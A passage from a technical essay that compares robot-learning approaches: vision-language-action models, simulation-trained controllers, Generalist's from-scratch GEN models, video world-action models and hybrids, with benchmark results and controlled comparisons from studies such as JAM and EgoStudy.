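These results don't show that controllers trained in simulation can replace VLAs, because the comparisons are mainly with human operators, other simulation methods and older imitation policies. VIRAL and DoorMan also each do one kind of job, while π0.5 can attempt many chores in an unfamiliar home.

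Contact is harder to simulate for hands than for feet. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says delicate skills, such as turning an object between the fingers, are difficult to transfer to real robots because simulators model touch sensors, motors and contact inaccurately. Soft materials are even harder to simulate. *DEXTERA* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes from a single photograph, handles only rigid and jointed objects. Xue and colleagues note in *VIRAL* that engineers can already simulate scooping rice or cutting garlic, but that each task needs its own careful tuning. Tuning simulations for every garment, cardboard box and kind of food could cost more than collecting recordings from real robots. Learned video simulators might avoid some of this tuning if their physics becomes reliable enough.

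Rewards are also harder to design. When the simulated robot in the door project grasped a handle but turned it badly, it was penalised for excessive force and sometimes fell, so it learned to avoid the handle. Xue and colleagues solved this by starting some attempts from saved moments later in the task. VIRAL did something similar with 200 demonstrations that people gave by remote control in the simulator. These raised the teacher's success rate from less than 10% to nearly 95%, so human demonstrations were important even though the project was meant to avoid collecting them on real robots.

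The VIRAL team, which Fan helped to lead, doubts the bolder claim. It says that a few days of good remote-control recordings can often beat months of simulation engineering on a particular task, and that training in simulation probably won't produce general-purpose robots in the near future. It expects simulation to supplement real recordings. *DEXTERA* supports that view, though it uses simulation to generate demonstrations for imitation, not for reinforcement learning. Three kinds of policy, including π0.5, averaged 29.2% success on real robots after training only on simulated data, and 61.9% after training on both simulated and real data. Better simulators could therefore improve VLAs as well as their rivals.

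But much of the VIRAL team's pessimism is about how much engineering work is needed, and AI is getting better at engineering. DexSim2Real already automates part of the tuning. If coding agents can build simulated kitchens and write rewards for thousands of chores, the November 2025 estimate could look too cautious within a few years. Soft materials and unreliable robot hands would remain difficult, but training a separate policy for each chore would take much less human work than it does now.

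## The case for networks built for robots from the start

Generalist AI, a startup founded in 2024, trains its models almost entirely from random weights, using recordings of people handling objects instead of data from simulated hands. The company's *Beyond World Models* (2026) says its team co-invented VLAs, but the company has never called its own models VLAs or world models.

Andrew Barry, its chief technology officer, explained the reasoning in Automated's *Andrew Barry on Why Dexterity Is the Next Breakthrough in Physical AI* (2026). A network has limited capacity, which developers can use for knowledge from Wikipedia or for knowledge of friction, contact and how objects move. He thinks the physical knowledge is much more useful to a robot that works with its hands, and calls a VLA's pretrained weights a "crutch" that a company with enough data can do without. Video and language can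 be added later, on top of a base of physical experience. He disagrees with Levine less than it seems, since both put robot data first, but Levine wants the network to start from a VLM.

### Recording hands without a robot

Collecting data by remote control requires a working robot at every collection site. Generalist's "data hands" are pincers that people wear while doing ordinary jobs, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026) traces the idea to the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a research project in which people worked with hand-operated grippers fitted with GoPro cameras.

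Suppose someone uses such a gripper to put a plate in a rack. In UMI, software works out the gripper's path from the camera's changing view and a motion sensor, and uses markers on the fingers to measure how far they are open. This produces a video paired with the gripper's changes in position, rotation and opening, much like a recording from a robot arm. When a robot later runs the policy, ordinary software finds the joint angles that move its own gripper the same way. The robot's gripper has to resemble the one in the recordings, so Generalist builds both.

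People who wear the device can feel what they are holding, so they work faster and more smoothly than remote operators. The robot also learns their mistakes. Barry said some policies learned to miss an object before picking it up, because the people in the recordings often did.

Generalist had 270,000 hours of these recordings by November 2025 and more than 500,000 by April 2026, about 50 times as much as π0 learned from. Outside researchers have little open data of this kind, so they can't easily test the effects of training on so much of it.

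### What Generalist has published

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 that more pretraining data reduced errors on later tasks in a predictable way:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting the next action after training on a particular group of tasks, $D$ is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. If $\alpha_D$ were 0.1, for example, a doubling would reduce the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. If Generalist's curve holds up, robotics has reached the stage of predictable gains, at least for this company's data, although Levine said in 2026 that it had not.

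In blind comparisons, success on real robots also rose with pretraining data. This matters because a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better. Networks with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept improving.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist's *GEN-1* compares the model with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining. GEN-1's pretraining data contains no robots, and the model needed about an hour of robot data per task.

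| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns is good evidence that recordings of human hands can prepare a network for robot work. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. Neither comparison includes a network that started from a VLM, so the results don't test the company's bolder claim that, with enough data and computing power, "training from scratch always wins."

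Generalist reported all these figures itself, on tasks it chose. It has also shown robots folding boxes 200 times in a row and T-shirts 86 times. If the company didn't select those runs from several attempts, they imply success rates of at least about 98% and 96%. In June 2026 it demonstrated box folding and vacuum repair live at a trade show. Even at 99%, a robot that folds a box in 12 seconds would fail about once every 20 minutes of folding. The company says some tasks need higher rates and others haven't reached 99%.

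The newest model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a task after a single demonstration. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes putting a recording of the demonstration, three to 12 seconds long, into the model's 30-second memory, with no further training. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small weight updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

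GEN-1.5 also produced a good counterexample to the idea that common sense has to come from text. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot could do it with a banana instead. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched its recordings and found no dustpan used that way. This is only an anecdote, like Levine's robot with the oven, but web text is a less likely explanation here. However, the example concerns what objects can be used for, which a robot might learn by handling them. Knowing that a dropped plate is dirty again is a different kind of knowledge, and Generalist's published tasks, mostly for two arms at a table, hardly test it.

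### Small networks and what the benchmarks measure

Some researchers with far less data have found that small networks do surprisingly well without a VLM or a video generator. Chen, Yang and colleagues built CoRP, which has 49 million parameters (*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, 2026). Yang, Su and colleagues trained a policy with 500 million parameters, 300 million of them in a frozen image encoder, in about 110 hours on one gaming graphics card (*LiLa-WAM*, 2026). LiLa-WAM predicts future image features rather than generating video.

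Both teams used LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0. RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 two-arm tasks, with a randomised setting that varies the appearance of the scene.

| Policy | Parameters | LIBERO | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP | 0.049 billion | 97.0% | 75.8% | 73.4% |
| LiLa-WAM | 0.5 billion | 97.1% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| Motus, with a video generator | 8 billion | 97.7% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
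| π0.5, according to Chen and colleagues | 3.3 billion | 96.9% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| π0.5, according to Yang and colleagues | 3 billion | – | 82.7% | 76.8% |

The two RoboTwin scores for π0.5 differ by 40 points in the clean setting, presumably because of differences in training or testing. That gap is much larger than LiLa-WAM's lead over π0.5 or Motus, so the table is weak evidence about which kind of policy is best. It is better evidence that a network can score well on these tests without billions of parameters.

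CoRP's image encoder divides each camera view into 256 patches, and a small module, guided by the instruction, compresses them into 48 tokens. To investigate why CoRP works, Chen and colleagues passed on all 256 patches instead. The LIBERO score fell from 97.0% to 83.2%, and the instruction had much less influence on what visual information reached the part of the model that generates movements.

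Their language test shows how little these benchmarks require of a model. In one part of LIBERO, several goals share the same scene, and removing the instruction reduced success from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a random choice among ten goals would give. On RoboTwin, where the scene reveals the task, removing the instruction raised success from 75.8% to 78.5%. CoRP had also trained on 27,500 demonstrations of the same 50 tasks. A VLM's knowledge of the world is almost no help in such a test, so a model that matches a VLA there may not match it in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chen and colleagues say they did not test this.

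CoRP was also tested on real robots, after pretraining on more than 10,000 hours of private recordings. It placed a cup on a plate in all 12 trials and moved a spoon into a bowl in 9 of 10, but no other policy was tested for comparison. Generalist's finding that one-billion-parameter networks stop improving also suggests that a network as small as CoRP could not make use of half a million hours of data. If so, the small networks support Generalist's approach less than they seem to, because they show that narrow tasks need little capacity, while Generalist is betting that broad skill needs a lot.

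### Geometry instead of language or video

Song, Li and colleagues argue in *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) that the two main kinds of backbone, VLMs and video generators, learn the wrong thing. To grasp a cup, a robot needs to know its position and orientation in three dimensions. These models learn mostly from flat images, in which pushing an object away and lifting it can look alike. They say adding a depth-aware encoder to a VLM may not help enough, because the information still has to pass through the VLM's mostly two-dimensional features.

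The VGA policy uses VGGT, a network pretrained to reconstruct the shape of a scene from several views, instead of a vision-language model. During training, VGA predicts depth and camera position as well as actions, to preserve what VGGT learned about geometry. It scored 98.1% on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. The results on LIBERO-Plus are more useful. VGA scored 86.0% when the cameras were moved, compared with 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, but both scored 81.5% when the instructions were reworded.

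The argument predicts this pattern, with a large gain where geometry matters and none where language matters. But the LIBERO-Plus comparison omits π0.5, and VGA differs from OpenVLA-OFT in more than its backbone. *VLM4VLA* also suggests that a VLA could get some of the same gain from a better vision encoder.

### Touch and force

Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist who led a robotics group at MIT, thinks better vision won't be enough. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach hand skills from videos of people. "Collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data," he says (quoted in Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Human dexterity depends on dense touch sensors in the fingertips and on sensing the position and effort of the whole body, and cameras don't record any of this information.

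He also draws on how machine learning succeeded in other fields. In speech recognition, engineers first cut the raw sound into short frames and frequency bands, using decades of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. Touch has no comparable research tradition, so he doubts that a large network will make up for missing touch data by learning from more video. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

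Other researchers support the premise more than the forecast. In the survey *Learning Physical Interaction*, Shan (2026) says that delicate contact depends on controlling force as well as on vision. *Tactile Sensing in Robot Manipulation (2020–2026)* finds that touch clearly matters for such tasks but that industry rarely uses it. Touch sensors may still be too fragile or expensive, or many commercial jobs may not need them.

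Brooks's forecast already looks too pessimistic about what cameras can do. He took his examples of what humanoids couldn't do from a list by Holson, and Levine says Physical Intelligence has since solved nearly every task on it. Its robots had simple grippers, though, so this doesn't show that humanlike hands can do without touch. Generalist's approach also partly answers Brooks, because the people wearing its devices can feel an object slip and adjust their grip. Their movements therefore reflect touch even when the recording doesn't measure it, but a robot can copy the adjustment only if the slip is visible or some other sensor detects it.

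### How much is really from scratch

All of these policies use some outside pretraining. Barry said 99% of GEN-1's parameters were trained from scratch. Performance fell when the company tried removing the other 1%, but it had less data then and hasn't repeated the experiment. Barry suspects it could now train the whole model from scratch.

The small networks depend on pretraining much more. LiLa-WAM's frozen encoder, DINOv3, accounts for 60% of its parameters. CoRP starts from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and its LIBERO score fell to 78.1% when the encoder started from random weights instead. Chen and colleagues also found that freezing the encoder reduced the score to 77.2%. LiLa-WAM does well with a frozen encoder, perhaps because its encoder is more than ten times larger. CoRP and VGA also use pretrained text encoders. These policies are evidence that robot control doesn't need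 a large language or video backbone, but not that it can do without learning from general images.

### Giving the robot a task

A policy without a language backbone still needs some way to receive requests. LiLa-WAM represents each task $\tau$ as the average change that its demonstrations bring about:

$$u_\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_\tau|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_\tau}\left(g_T^e - g_0^e\right)$$

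Here $\mathcal{E}_\tau$ is the set of demonstrations, and $g_0^e$ and $g_T^e$ are the image features of the first and last frames of demonstration $e$. The vector for closing a drawer is roughly the features of a closed drawer minus those of an open one. This method needs no text, but a task that nobody has demonstrated has no vector, and every request for the same task gets the same vector.

*AR-WAM* (Jiang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) leaves language to a separate AI agent. When asked for the red mug, the agent draws a box around it in the camera image and chooses a skill, such as "pick", from a list. A policy with 500 million parameters and no language encoder carries out the movement, and the agent checks the result before giving the next command. AR-WAM averaged 85.7% on RoboTwin's two settings and took 14 milliseconds to choose its actions. A box identifies one of several similar mugs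 more reliably than a phrase does. But the agent can choose only skills on the list, and the robot still needs a language model outside the policy.

Generalist's demonstrations are a third option. Showing a robot how to press two Lego bricks together is easier than describing it, and GEN-1.5 can link two demonstrated tasks into one longer job. Demonstrations are much less convenient for asking a robot to make dinner at six or telling it what not to touch. GEN-1.5 also accepts language, and Barry said the company had already done a little work on using language to steer its models.

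## The case that the approaches will merge

Others besides Generalist are borrowing from their rivals, and Moritz Reuss of NVIDIA's Seattle Robotics Lab expects this to lead the approaches to merge. In his June 2026 survey of WAMs for NVIDIA, he forecast that WAMs would become the second major recipe for robot policies, alongside VLAs, and that the eventual winner would probably be a hybrid of the two.

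Interest in WAMs had grown quickly. Eight months earlier, Reuss wrote in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026* (2025) that policies based on video prediction were far less popular than VLAs built on VLMs. He found 164 papers with the keyword "Vision-Language-Action" among the submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, up from nine the year before. He hoped for more work on video and thought its computing requirements were holding it back. By June, WAM papers were appearing in his reading digest almost daily. After such a fast change, the field could easily change again.

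Reuss expects a merger because each approach has a weakness that the other might fix. The instruction given to a vision-language-action model leaves out details that a picture of the result would settle, but a video model may predict the wrong step, as DreamZero did when it tried to get the bread before opening the oven.

### A picture between the words and the movement

Physical Intelligence calls π0.7, its policy from April 2026, a VLA, but the policy can work with an image generator. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a chain of three models:

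$$\hat\ell \sim \pi_{\text{high}}(\,\cdot \mid o, \ell, h), \qquad g \sim p_\psi(\,\cdot \mid o, \hat\ell, m), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o, \ell, \hat\ell, g, m)$$

The high-level policy $\pi_{\text{high}}$ is a VLM that takes the observation $o$, the person's instruction $\ell$ and the list $h$ of earlier subtasks, and outputs the next subtask $\hat\ell$. The world model $p_\psi$ generates $g$, the views that the robot's cameras should have when the subtask is done. The main policy $\pi_\theta$ has a four-billion-parameter VLM backbone and an action expert with 860 million parameters, and it outputs the action chunk $a$. The label $m$ specifies the desired speed and quality, so the team can train on clumsy and failed attempts, labeled as such, and then request the best quality when the robot is working.

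One of the test tasks was to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The high-level policy might begin with "open the air fryer". This instruction specifies the object and the first step, but not where to grip the handle or how far to pull out the basket. The world model supplies those details by redrawing the current camera views with the basket open and the gripper in a suitable place. The action expert then generates 50 commands to move the robot towards the state in the pictures, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the policy runs again. The world model draws new pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. Once the basket is open, the high-level policy moves on to "pick up the sweet potato".

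The robot mainly lacked a plan. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026), when given only a one-line request, it made a few false starts and did part of the task. It did much better when a person told it the steps one at a time. The team then trained the high-level policy on those spoken steps, without recording any new movements, and the robot could do the task by itself.

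Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with and without the pictures. With words alone, it did better than earlier models on unusual requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and it did better still with pictures. The pictures helped most when a request went against the training data. For example, the data included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but not the reverse, and π0.7 succeeded at the reverse only with the pictures. The pictures made little difference on short new tasks such as scooping rice or spinning a desk fan.

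The pictures also helped π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the team had no laundry recordings. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

In the fridge experiment, π0.7 did not act reliably on the correct instructions until the image generator turned them into a picture. This complicates the idea that language picks the goal and the picture only fills in the details. The generator started from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model, half of which is a language model, so part of the benefit of the pictures may come from a second language model interpreting the subtask.

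### Separate networks that share attention

The models in π0.7 pass finished sentences and pictures to one another. *Motus* (Bi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) connects its models more closely. It combines a two-billion-parameter VLM, the five-billion-parameter version of Wan and an action network. Each network keeps its own weights, but all three share attention, the operation in which each token gathers information from the others. The action network can therefore use the VLM's features and the half-finished video while it is still generating a movement.

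Unlike DreamZero, Motus can add different amounts of noise to video and actions, so the same weights can do five jobs, depending on the network's inputs and outputs.

| Mode | Input besides the current image | Output |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | Instruction | Actions |
| World model | Actions | Future video |
| Inverse dynamics | Future video | Actions |
| Video generator | Instruction | Future video |
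| Joint prediction | Instruction | Future video and actions |

Motus learns from videos that have no motor commands by measuring how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. It compresses this motion into 14 numbers, about as many as a two-armed robot needs for one action. The action network trains on these numbers before it trains on data from the target robot.

Bi and colleagues report that Motus improves on π0.5 by 45% in simulation, but that figure probably depends on an unusually low score for π0.5. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared the models on RoboTwin 2.0 and found Motus ahead by only six points in clean scenes and ten in randomised ones. Two WAMs without a VLM, LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM, scored higher than Motus in both settings. Adding a VLM to a video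 model therefore showed no advantage on this benchmark, but RoboTwin is a poor test of whether there is one, since CoRP did no worse on it without any instructions.

BagelVLA, which Reuss groups with Motus in NVIDIA's survey, is aimed at longer tasks and alternates between generating language, images and actions.

### Using the future in training or at run time

Being-H0.7 predicts the future without generating video. During training, a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder turns the frames that come next into features, and one branch of the network compresses these into a short summary. Another branch learns to produce the same summary using only the information the robot would have at that moment. The developers remove the first branch after training, so the robot acts on the second branch's prediction. This resembles the teacher–student method used in simulation, with the future as the privileged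 information. According to NVIDIA's survey, Being-H0.7 was developed from an existing VLA and trained on 200,000 hours of first-person human video and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues use images for a similar purpose in WLA-0. Its two-billion-parameter VLM can write the next subtask, then outputs 64 vectors that describe how the scene is about to change. In training, a small image generator has to draw the future frame from those vectors and an action expert has to produce the movement from them, so the vectors must contain information about both the movement and its result. The image generator is normally off when the robot is working, and the policy then takes about 40 milliseconds per chunk on a gaming graphics card.

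Leaving the world model on lets a robot compare several futures before it moves. Cortex 2.0, from the startup Sereact, does this in industrial work. Its world model predicts several possible courses of action as compact features, scores each for progress, risk and efficiency, and passes on the best one to guide the robot. With a pile of parcels, for example, such a system could reject a grasp that would probably bring the pile down. Reuss treats Cortex 2.0 as a sign of where industry is heading, which doesn't show that scoring futures makes robots more reliable. WLA-0 can optionally compare futures too. Choosing among six candidates raised its score on LIBERO from 98.6% to 98.9%, but the score was already too close to 100% for the test to show much.

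### The cost of running both

π0.7 shows why few developers run a large language model and a large image generator together. Its image generator is nearly three times the size of the policy it serves. Drawing one set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s, NVIDIA's data-centre chips, while the policy itself needs only one. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, guided by the previous pictures, which may be out of date if something has slipped or fallen. Training both kinds of model is expensive too, and Reuss gives computing cost as the main reason there are so few systems that do everything. He expects most teams to have to choose one direction first.

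Some designs need less computation. *RealtimeWAM* (2026) describes recent shared-attention WAMs that run the video network only once per chunk, on the current image and the instruction. The action expert then reuses the network's internal features at every denoising step. But these designs save computation by leaving out part of the merged model. WLA-0 without its image generator is a VLM with an action expert, which is the design of π0. The WAMs in *RealtimeWAM* keep a video backbone but no longer generate video. If the need to save computation decides which designs are used, many hybrids may exist mainly during training, and the robot will run something close to an ordinary VLA or a stripped-down WAM.

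### When a hybrid is still a VLA

π0.7, Motus, Being-H0.7 and WLA-0 all contain a pretrained VLM. Reuss's forecast is therefore much less threatening to language backbones than Fan's.

The forecast is also hard to test. Cosmos 3 has a half that reads and writes text, and DreamZero has a text encoder, so a broad definition of "hybrid" could include almost anything. Reuss has also changed his definition of a VLA. In 2025 he included policies built on video generators, but in the 2026 survey he included only those that start from a VLM. DreamZero would be a VLA under the first definition but is a WAM under the second. Physical Intelligence calls π0.7 a VLA, while Reuss cites it as evidence for hybrids, so if its successors become dominant, both Reuss and Levine could claim to have been right. Reuss also calls robot models trained from scratch "another likely bet", so few outcomes would prove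 him wrong.

A fair test would classify hybrids by which component interprets the instruction, which chooses the goal, and which developers could remove without losing performance. If a language model interprets the instruction and chooses the goal, and the policy performs nearly as well without its world model, the system should count as a VLA. If the video model does both and the language model is dispensable, it should count as a WAM. A true hybrid would perform much worse if either model were removed. Developers would need to retrain the policy without the component as well as switch it off, because a world model that is unused when the robot runs may have been essential in training.

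By this test, WLA-0 is probably a VLA. Its VLM interprets the instruction and writes the subtasks. When Yang and colleagues trained the model without image prediction, it lost at most two points on RoboTwin and 0.7 on LIBERO. Training it without subtask prediction lowered its average on RMBench, a simulated test of long tasks that require memory, from 56.5% to 17.3%. They tested the two removals on different benchmarks, though, and image prediction might matter more on tasks with difficult physics.

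π0.7 is closer to a true hybrid. A language model chooses each subtask, and the policy can do many tasks without pictures, but it needed them to move food back to the fridge. Even then, the picture served a goal that had been set in words. On balance it is still a VLA, with a world model that some requests depend on.

Motus is harder to place because its video generator can also take written instructions. Researchers could hide the instruction from one network at a time and measure how much performance drops. In *Dynin-Robotics*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on whole policies. When they replaced the instruction with a random string of the same length, π0.5's success rate fell further than that of mimic-video, which works from a video model's internal features. This suggests that π0.5 relied more on the words. But the experiment covered only two simulated tasks, and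 π0.5 had been the better policy on one of them, so its success rate had further to fall there.

The test is harder to apply to Lee and colleagues' own policy, which uses a single network for language, goal images and actions and so has no separate world model to remove. They could only turn some of its predictions on and off. With altered instructions, the robot succeeded more often when the policy predicted a goal image first, and then the action together with the next camera image, than when it predicted the action alone.

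## What controlled comparisons show

When a WAM beats a VLA, the two policies usually differ in several ways at once, so the scores alone aren't enough to identify which difference mattered. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) separates three of these differences. First, the policies start from different pretrained weights. Second, most VLAs learn only the actions in the robot recordings, while a WAM trained on the same recordings also learns to predict the images that followed. Third, some WAMs continue predicting images while the robot works. Robot data often differs too, so Yu and colleagues trained their own policies only on each benchmark's demonstrations.

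### Learning from the future without drawing it

Fast-WAM, a policy from March 2026, had already shown that a WAM can act without generating video. It connects the five-billion-parameter version of Wan to an action expert with the same number of layers. Like other WAMs, it trains on future video and actions together, but when the robot is working, Wan only processes the current image once, and the action expert uses the resulting features. Any benefit from video prediction must therefore come from its effect on the weights during training.

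Yu and colleagues tested whether even training needs video generation, using policies they call Just Action Models (JAM). Suppose a recording shows an arm putting a moka pot on a stove. The backbone gets the current image and the instruction. A second network, the *anchor*, gets the image recorded 16 steps later and turns it into features. A small prediction head predicts those features from the backbone's features, and training adjusts both the head and the backbone to reduce the prediction error. After training, the developers discard the anchor and the head, and the robot runs only the backbone and the action expert.

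The three kinds of policy differ in what training tries to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{WAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{JAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_F \mathcal{L}_F .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ is the flow-matching error on the actions, $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the error in generating future images, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the error in predicting future features. The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_F$ set how much the future counts. The feature error is

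$$\mathcal{L}_F = 1 - \frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(\hat y_{tn},\ \mathrm{sg}(y_{tn})\bigr),$$

where $y_{tn}$ is the anchor's feature vector for image patch $n$ at time $t$, $\hat y_{tn}$ is the prediction, $T$ is the number of times and $N$ is the number of patches. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, so a perfect prediction costs nothing. As in V-JEPA, $\mathrm{sg}$ stops training from changing the target. Here the anchor never changes at all, so collapse is not a danger.

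### What the future adds

Most of the useful results come from LIBERO-Plus. Policies train on ordinary LIBERO, in which a simulated arm does 40 tabletop tasks, and then attempt the same tasks with a change to the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the image or the layout of the objects. Ordinary LIBERO has become too easy for comparing good policies, since most of the recent ones score above 95%. Yu and colleagues used a fixed sample of 1,506 altered tasks, with one attempt at each.

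| Backbone | Actions only | Also generates the future | Also predicts future features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, a video generator (5 billion parameters) | 45.6% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Ovis-U1, an image generator (1.1 billion) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 80.0% |
| DINOv2-L, an image encoder (0.3 billion) | 68.3% | – | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5, a VLM (2 billion) | 77.0% | – | 81.1% |

Within each row, the policy's architecture, data and training budget stay the same. The Wan row lists Fast-WAM without its video loss, Fast-WAM itself and JAM, in that order. Learning about the future helped every backbone, and predicting features helped the two generators more than generating images did. The advantage of predicting features is statistically solid for these particular trained policies, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 11.7 points for Wan and 12.2 to 17.1 for Ovis-U1. Two further training runs of each gave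 almost the same scores.

However, the size of the gain depends heavily on which features the policy has to predict. With Wan's own features as the target, JAM scored 55.6%, no better than Fast-WAM. The 64.5% came from predicting the output of Wan's video compressor, which contains enough detail to rebuild the picture. The best target for this backbone was therefore close to pixels, which is some evidence against LeCun's argument that pixels are the wrong thing to predict. But Ovis-U1 did better with learned features (80.0%) than with compressed images (76.4%). Even an anchor with random weights helped both backbones. Because Yu and colleagues compared these targets on the same benchmark they report, the best scores are probably slightly too high.

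Whether the head predicted the future mattered more consistently. When it predicted features of the current image instead, Wan scored 44.6%, slightly worse than with no extra loss, and Ovis-U1 scored 69.7%. This supports a modest version of the case for world models. A policy benefits from learning what happens next, but it can learn this without generating video, and a VLM can learn it too.

### Which backbone came out ahead

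With future prediction, the VLM scored 1.2 points higher than the image generator, completing 1,222 tasks against 1,204. The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points if the results are independent, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this size. A sharper test is possible because both policies attempted the same tasks. Their scores in the seven categories differ so much that one policy must have succeeded where the other failed on at least 102 tasks, and chance could still produce a lead of 18 among that many.

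In the category of reworded instructions, the image generator scored 84.8%, the VLM 71.7%, and JAM with Wan 92.6%. The VLM did better when the arm started in a new pose or the objects had moved. This is roughly the reverse of Fan's complaint that VLAs handle nouns but not verbs. One plausible reason is that the generators receive instructions through a separate, frozen text encoder, whereas training on robot data keeps changing the weights the VLM uses to process language. Driess and colleagues described that kind of damage in 2025. If this is right, careless training could erase the advantage in language that a VLA gets from starting as a language model.

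Yu and colleagues warn that differences in architecture and in how the action expert connects to the backbone "prevent isolating pretraining effects". The backbones also differ in size. On ordinary LIBERO, pretrained Wan reached 97.7%, while Wan with random starting weights reached at most 84.4%, so pretraining of some sort clearly matters, but the experiments don't show which sort is best.

*Faster-WAM* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the warning about architecture should be taken seriously. It kept Fast-WAM's backbone and its way of skipping video, but replaced the 30-layer action expert with a single layer that reads a learned mixture of all of Wan's layers. That layer also gets the instruction and the joint positions only through Wan. On LIBERO-Plus, Faster-WAM scored 78.3% and Fast-WAM 51.5%. With the cameras moved, the score rose from 16.4% to 76.5%. Fast-WAM's figures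 came from earlier papers that some of the same researchers co-wrote, and its total varies between papers from 49.1% to 55.3%. Even the highest total leaves a gap of more than 20 points, which no plausible correction would remove.

Rebuilding the connection between the backbone and the action expert improved a video policy more than any change of training loss in JAM. The developers suspect that a large action module overfits to the few demonstrations and wastes the information in the backbone. Video backbones will look weak in a comparison that uses Fast-WAM to represent them, but nearly as good as a VLM in one that uses Faster-WAM.

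The ranking is different again on RoboTwin 2.0, whose randomised scenes add clutter, odd lighting, unfamiliar textures, a different table height and reworded instructions. JAM scored 93.1% with the image generator FLUX.2, 91.4% with Wan, 89.9% with Ovis-U1 and 89.8% with the VLM. With 10,000 trials per policy, FLUX.2's 3.3-point lead over the VLM is unlikely to be due to chance variation between trials, but FLUX.2 has four billion parameters, about twice as many as the VLM. Replacing image generation with feature prediction changed the scores by less than one point here, perhaps because the training data already included randomised scenes.

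### More human video

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) varied the data instead. It trained a VLA and a WAM on first-person video of people using their hands, mixed with robot recordings. In every run, the same 350 or so hours of robot data supplied a quarter of the training examples. The rest came from human video, drawn from between 1% and 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. A model limited to 1% therefore trained for just as long but repeated the same clips more often. Both models predicted the positions of wrists and fingertips, which people and robots with hands have in common.

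Yuan and colleagues conclude that WAMs do better when human video is scarce and that VLAs gain more as the amount grows. However, the VLA gained more on only one measure, the error in predicting where the wrist will move. Going from 1% to 100% of the human video reduced that error by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the WAM on recordings from a real robot, and by 14.6% and 9.6% on simulated ones. Success rates on a simulated humanoid, after further training, rose by nearly the same amount, from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the WAM.

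Each of those rates comes from 240 trials, so the standard error is about 3.2 points for each rate and 4.5 points for the difference between two rates. With all the human video, the WAM succeeded 109 times and the VLA 105 times, a difference of about a third of a standard error. The improvement from human video is only slightly more than one standard error for each policy, so the success rates alone don't establish it. The improvement is probably real, though, because prediction error on the real-robot recordings fell with each increase in human video.

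The comparison also gave the WAM some advantages. Its backbone, an older and larger version of Wan, has 14 billion parameters, while the VLA's has four billion. When Yuan and colleagues switched the WAM to the five-billion-parameter Wan, more human video did little to improve its predictions. DreamZero also depended on a large video backbone. The VLA, by contrast, gained about as much from the extra video with four billion parameters as with eight. The main experiment also took training samples evenly across each complete action, which suited the WAM, while the VLA did better with samples at fixed intervals. At similar sizes, the evidence slightly favours the VLA for learning from people.

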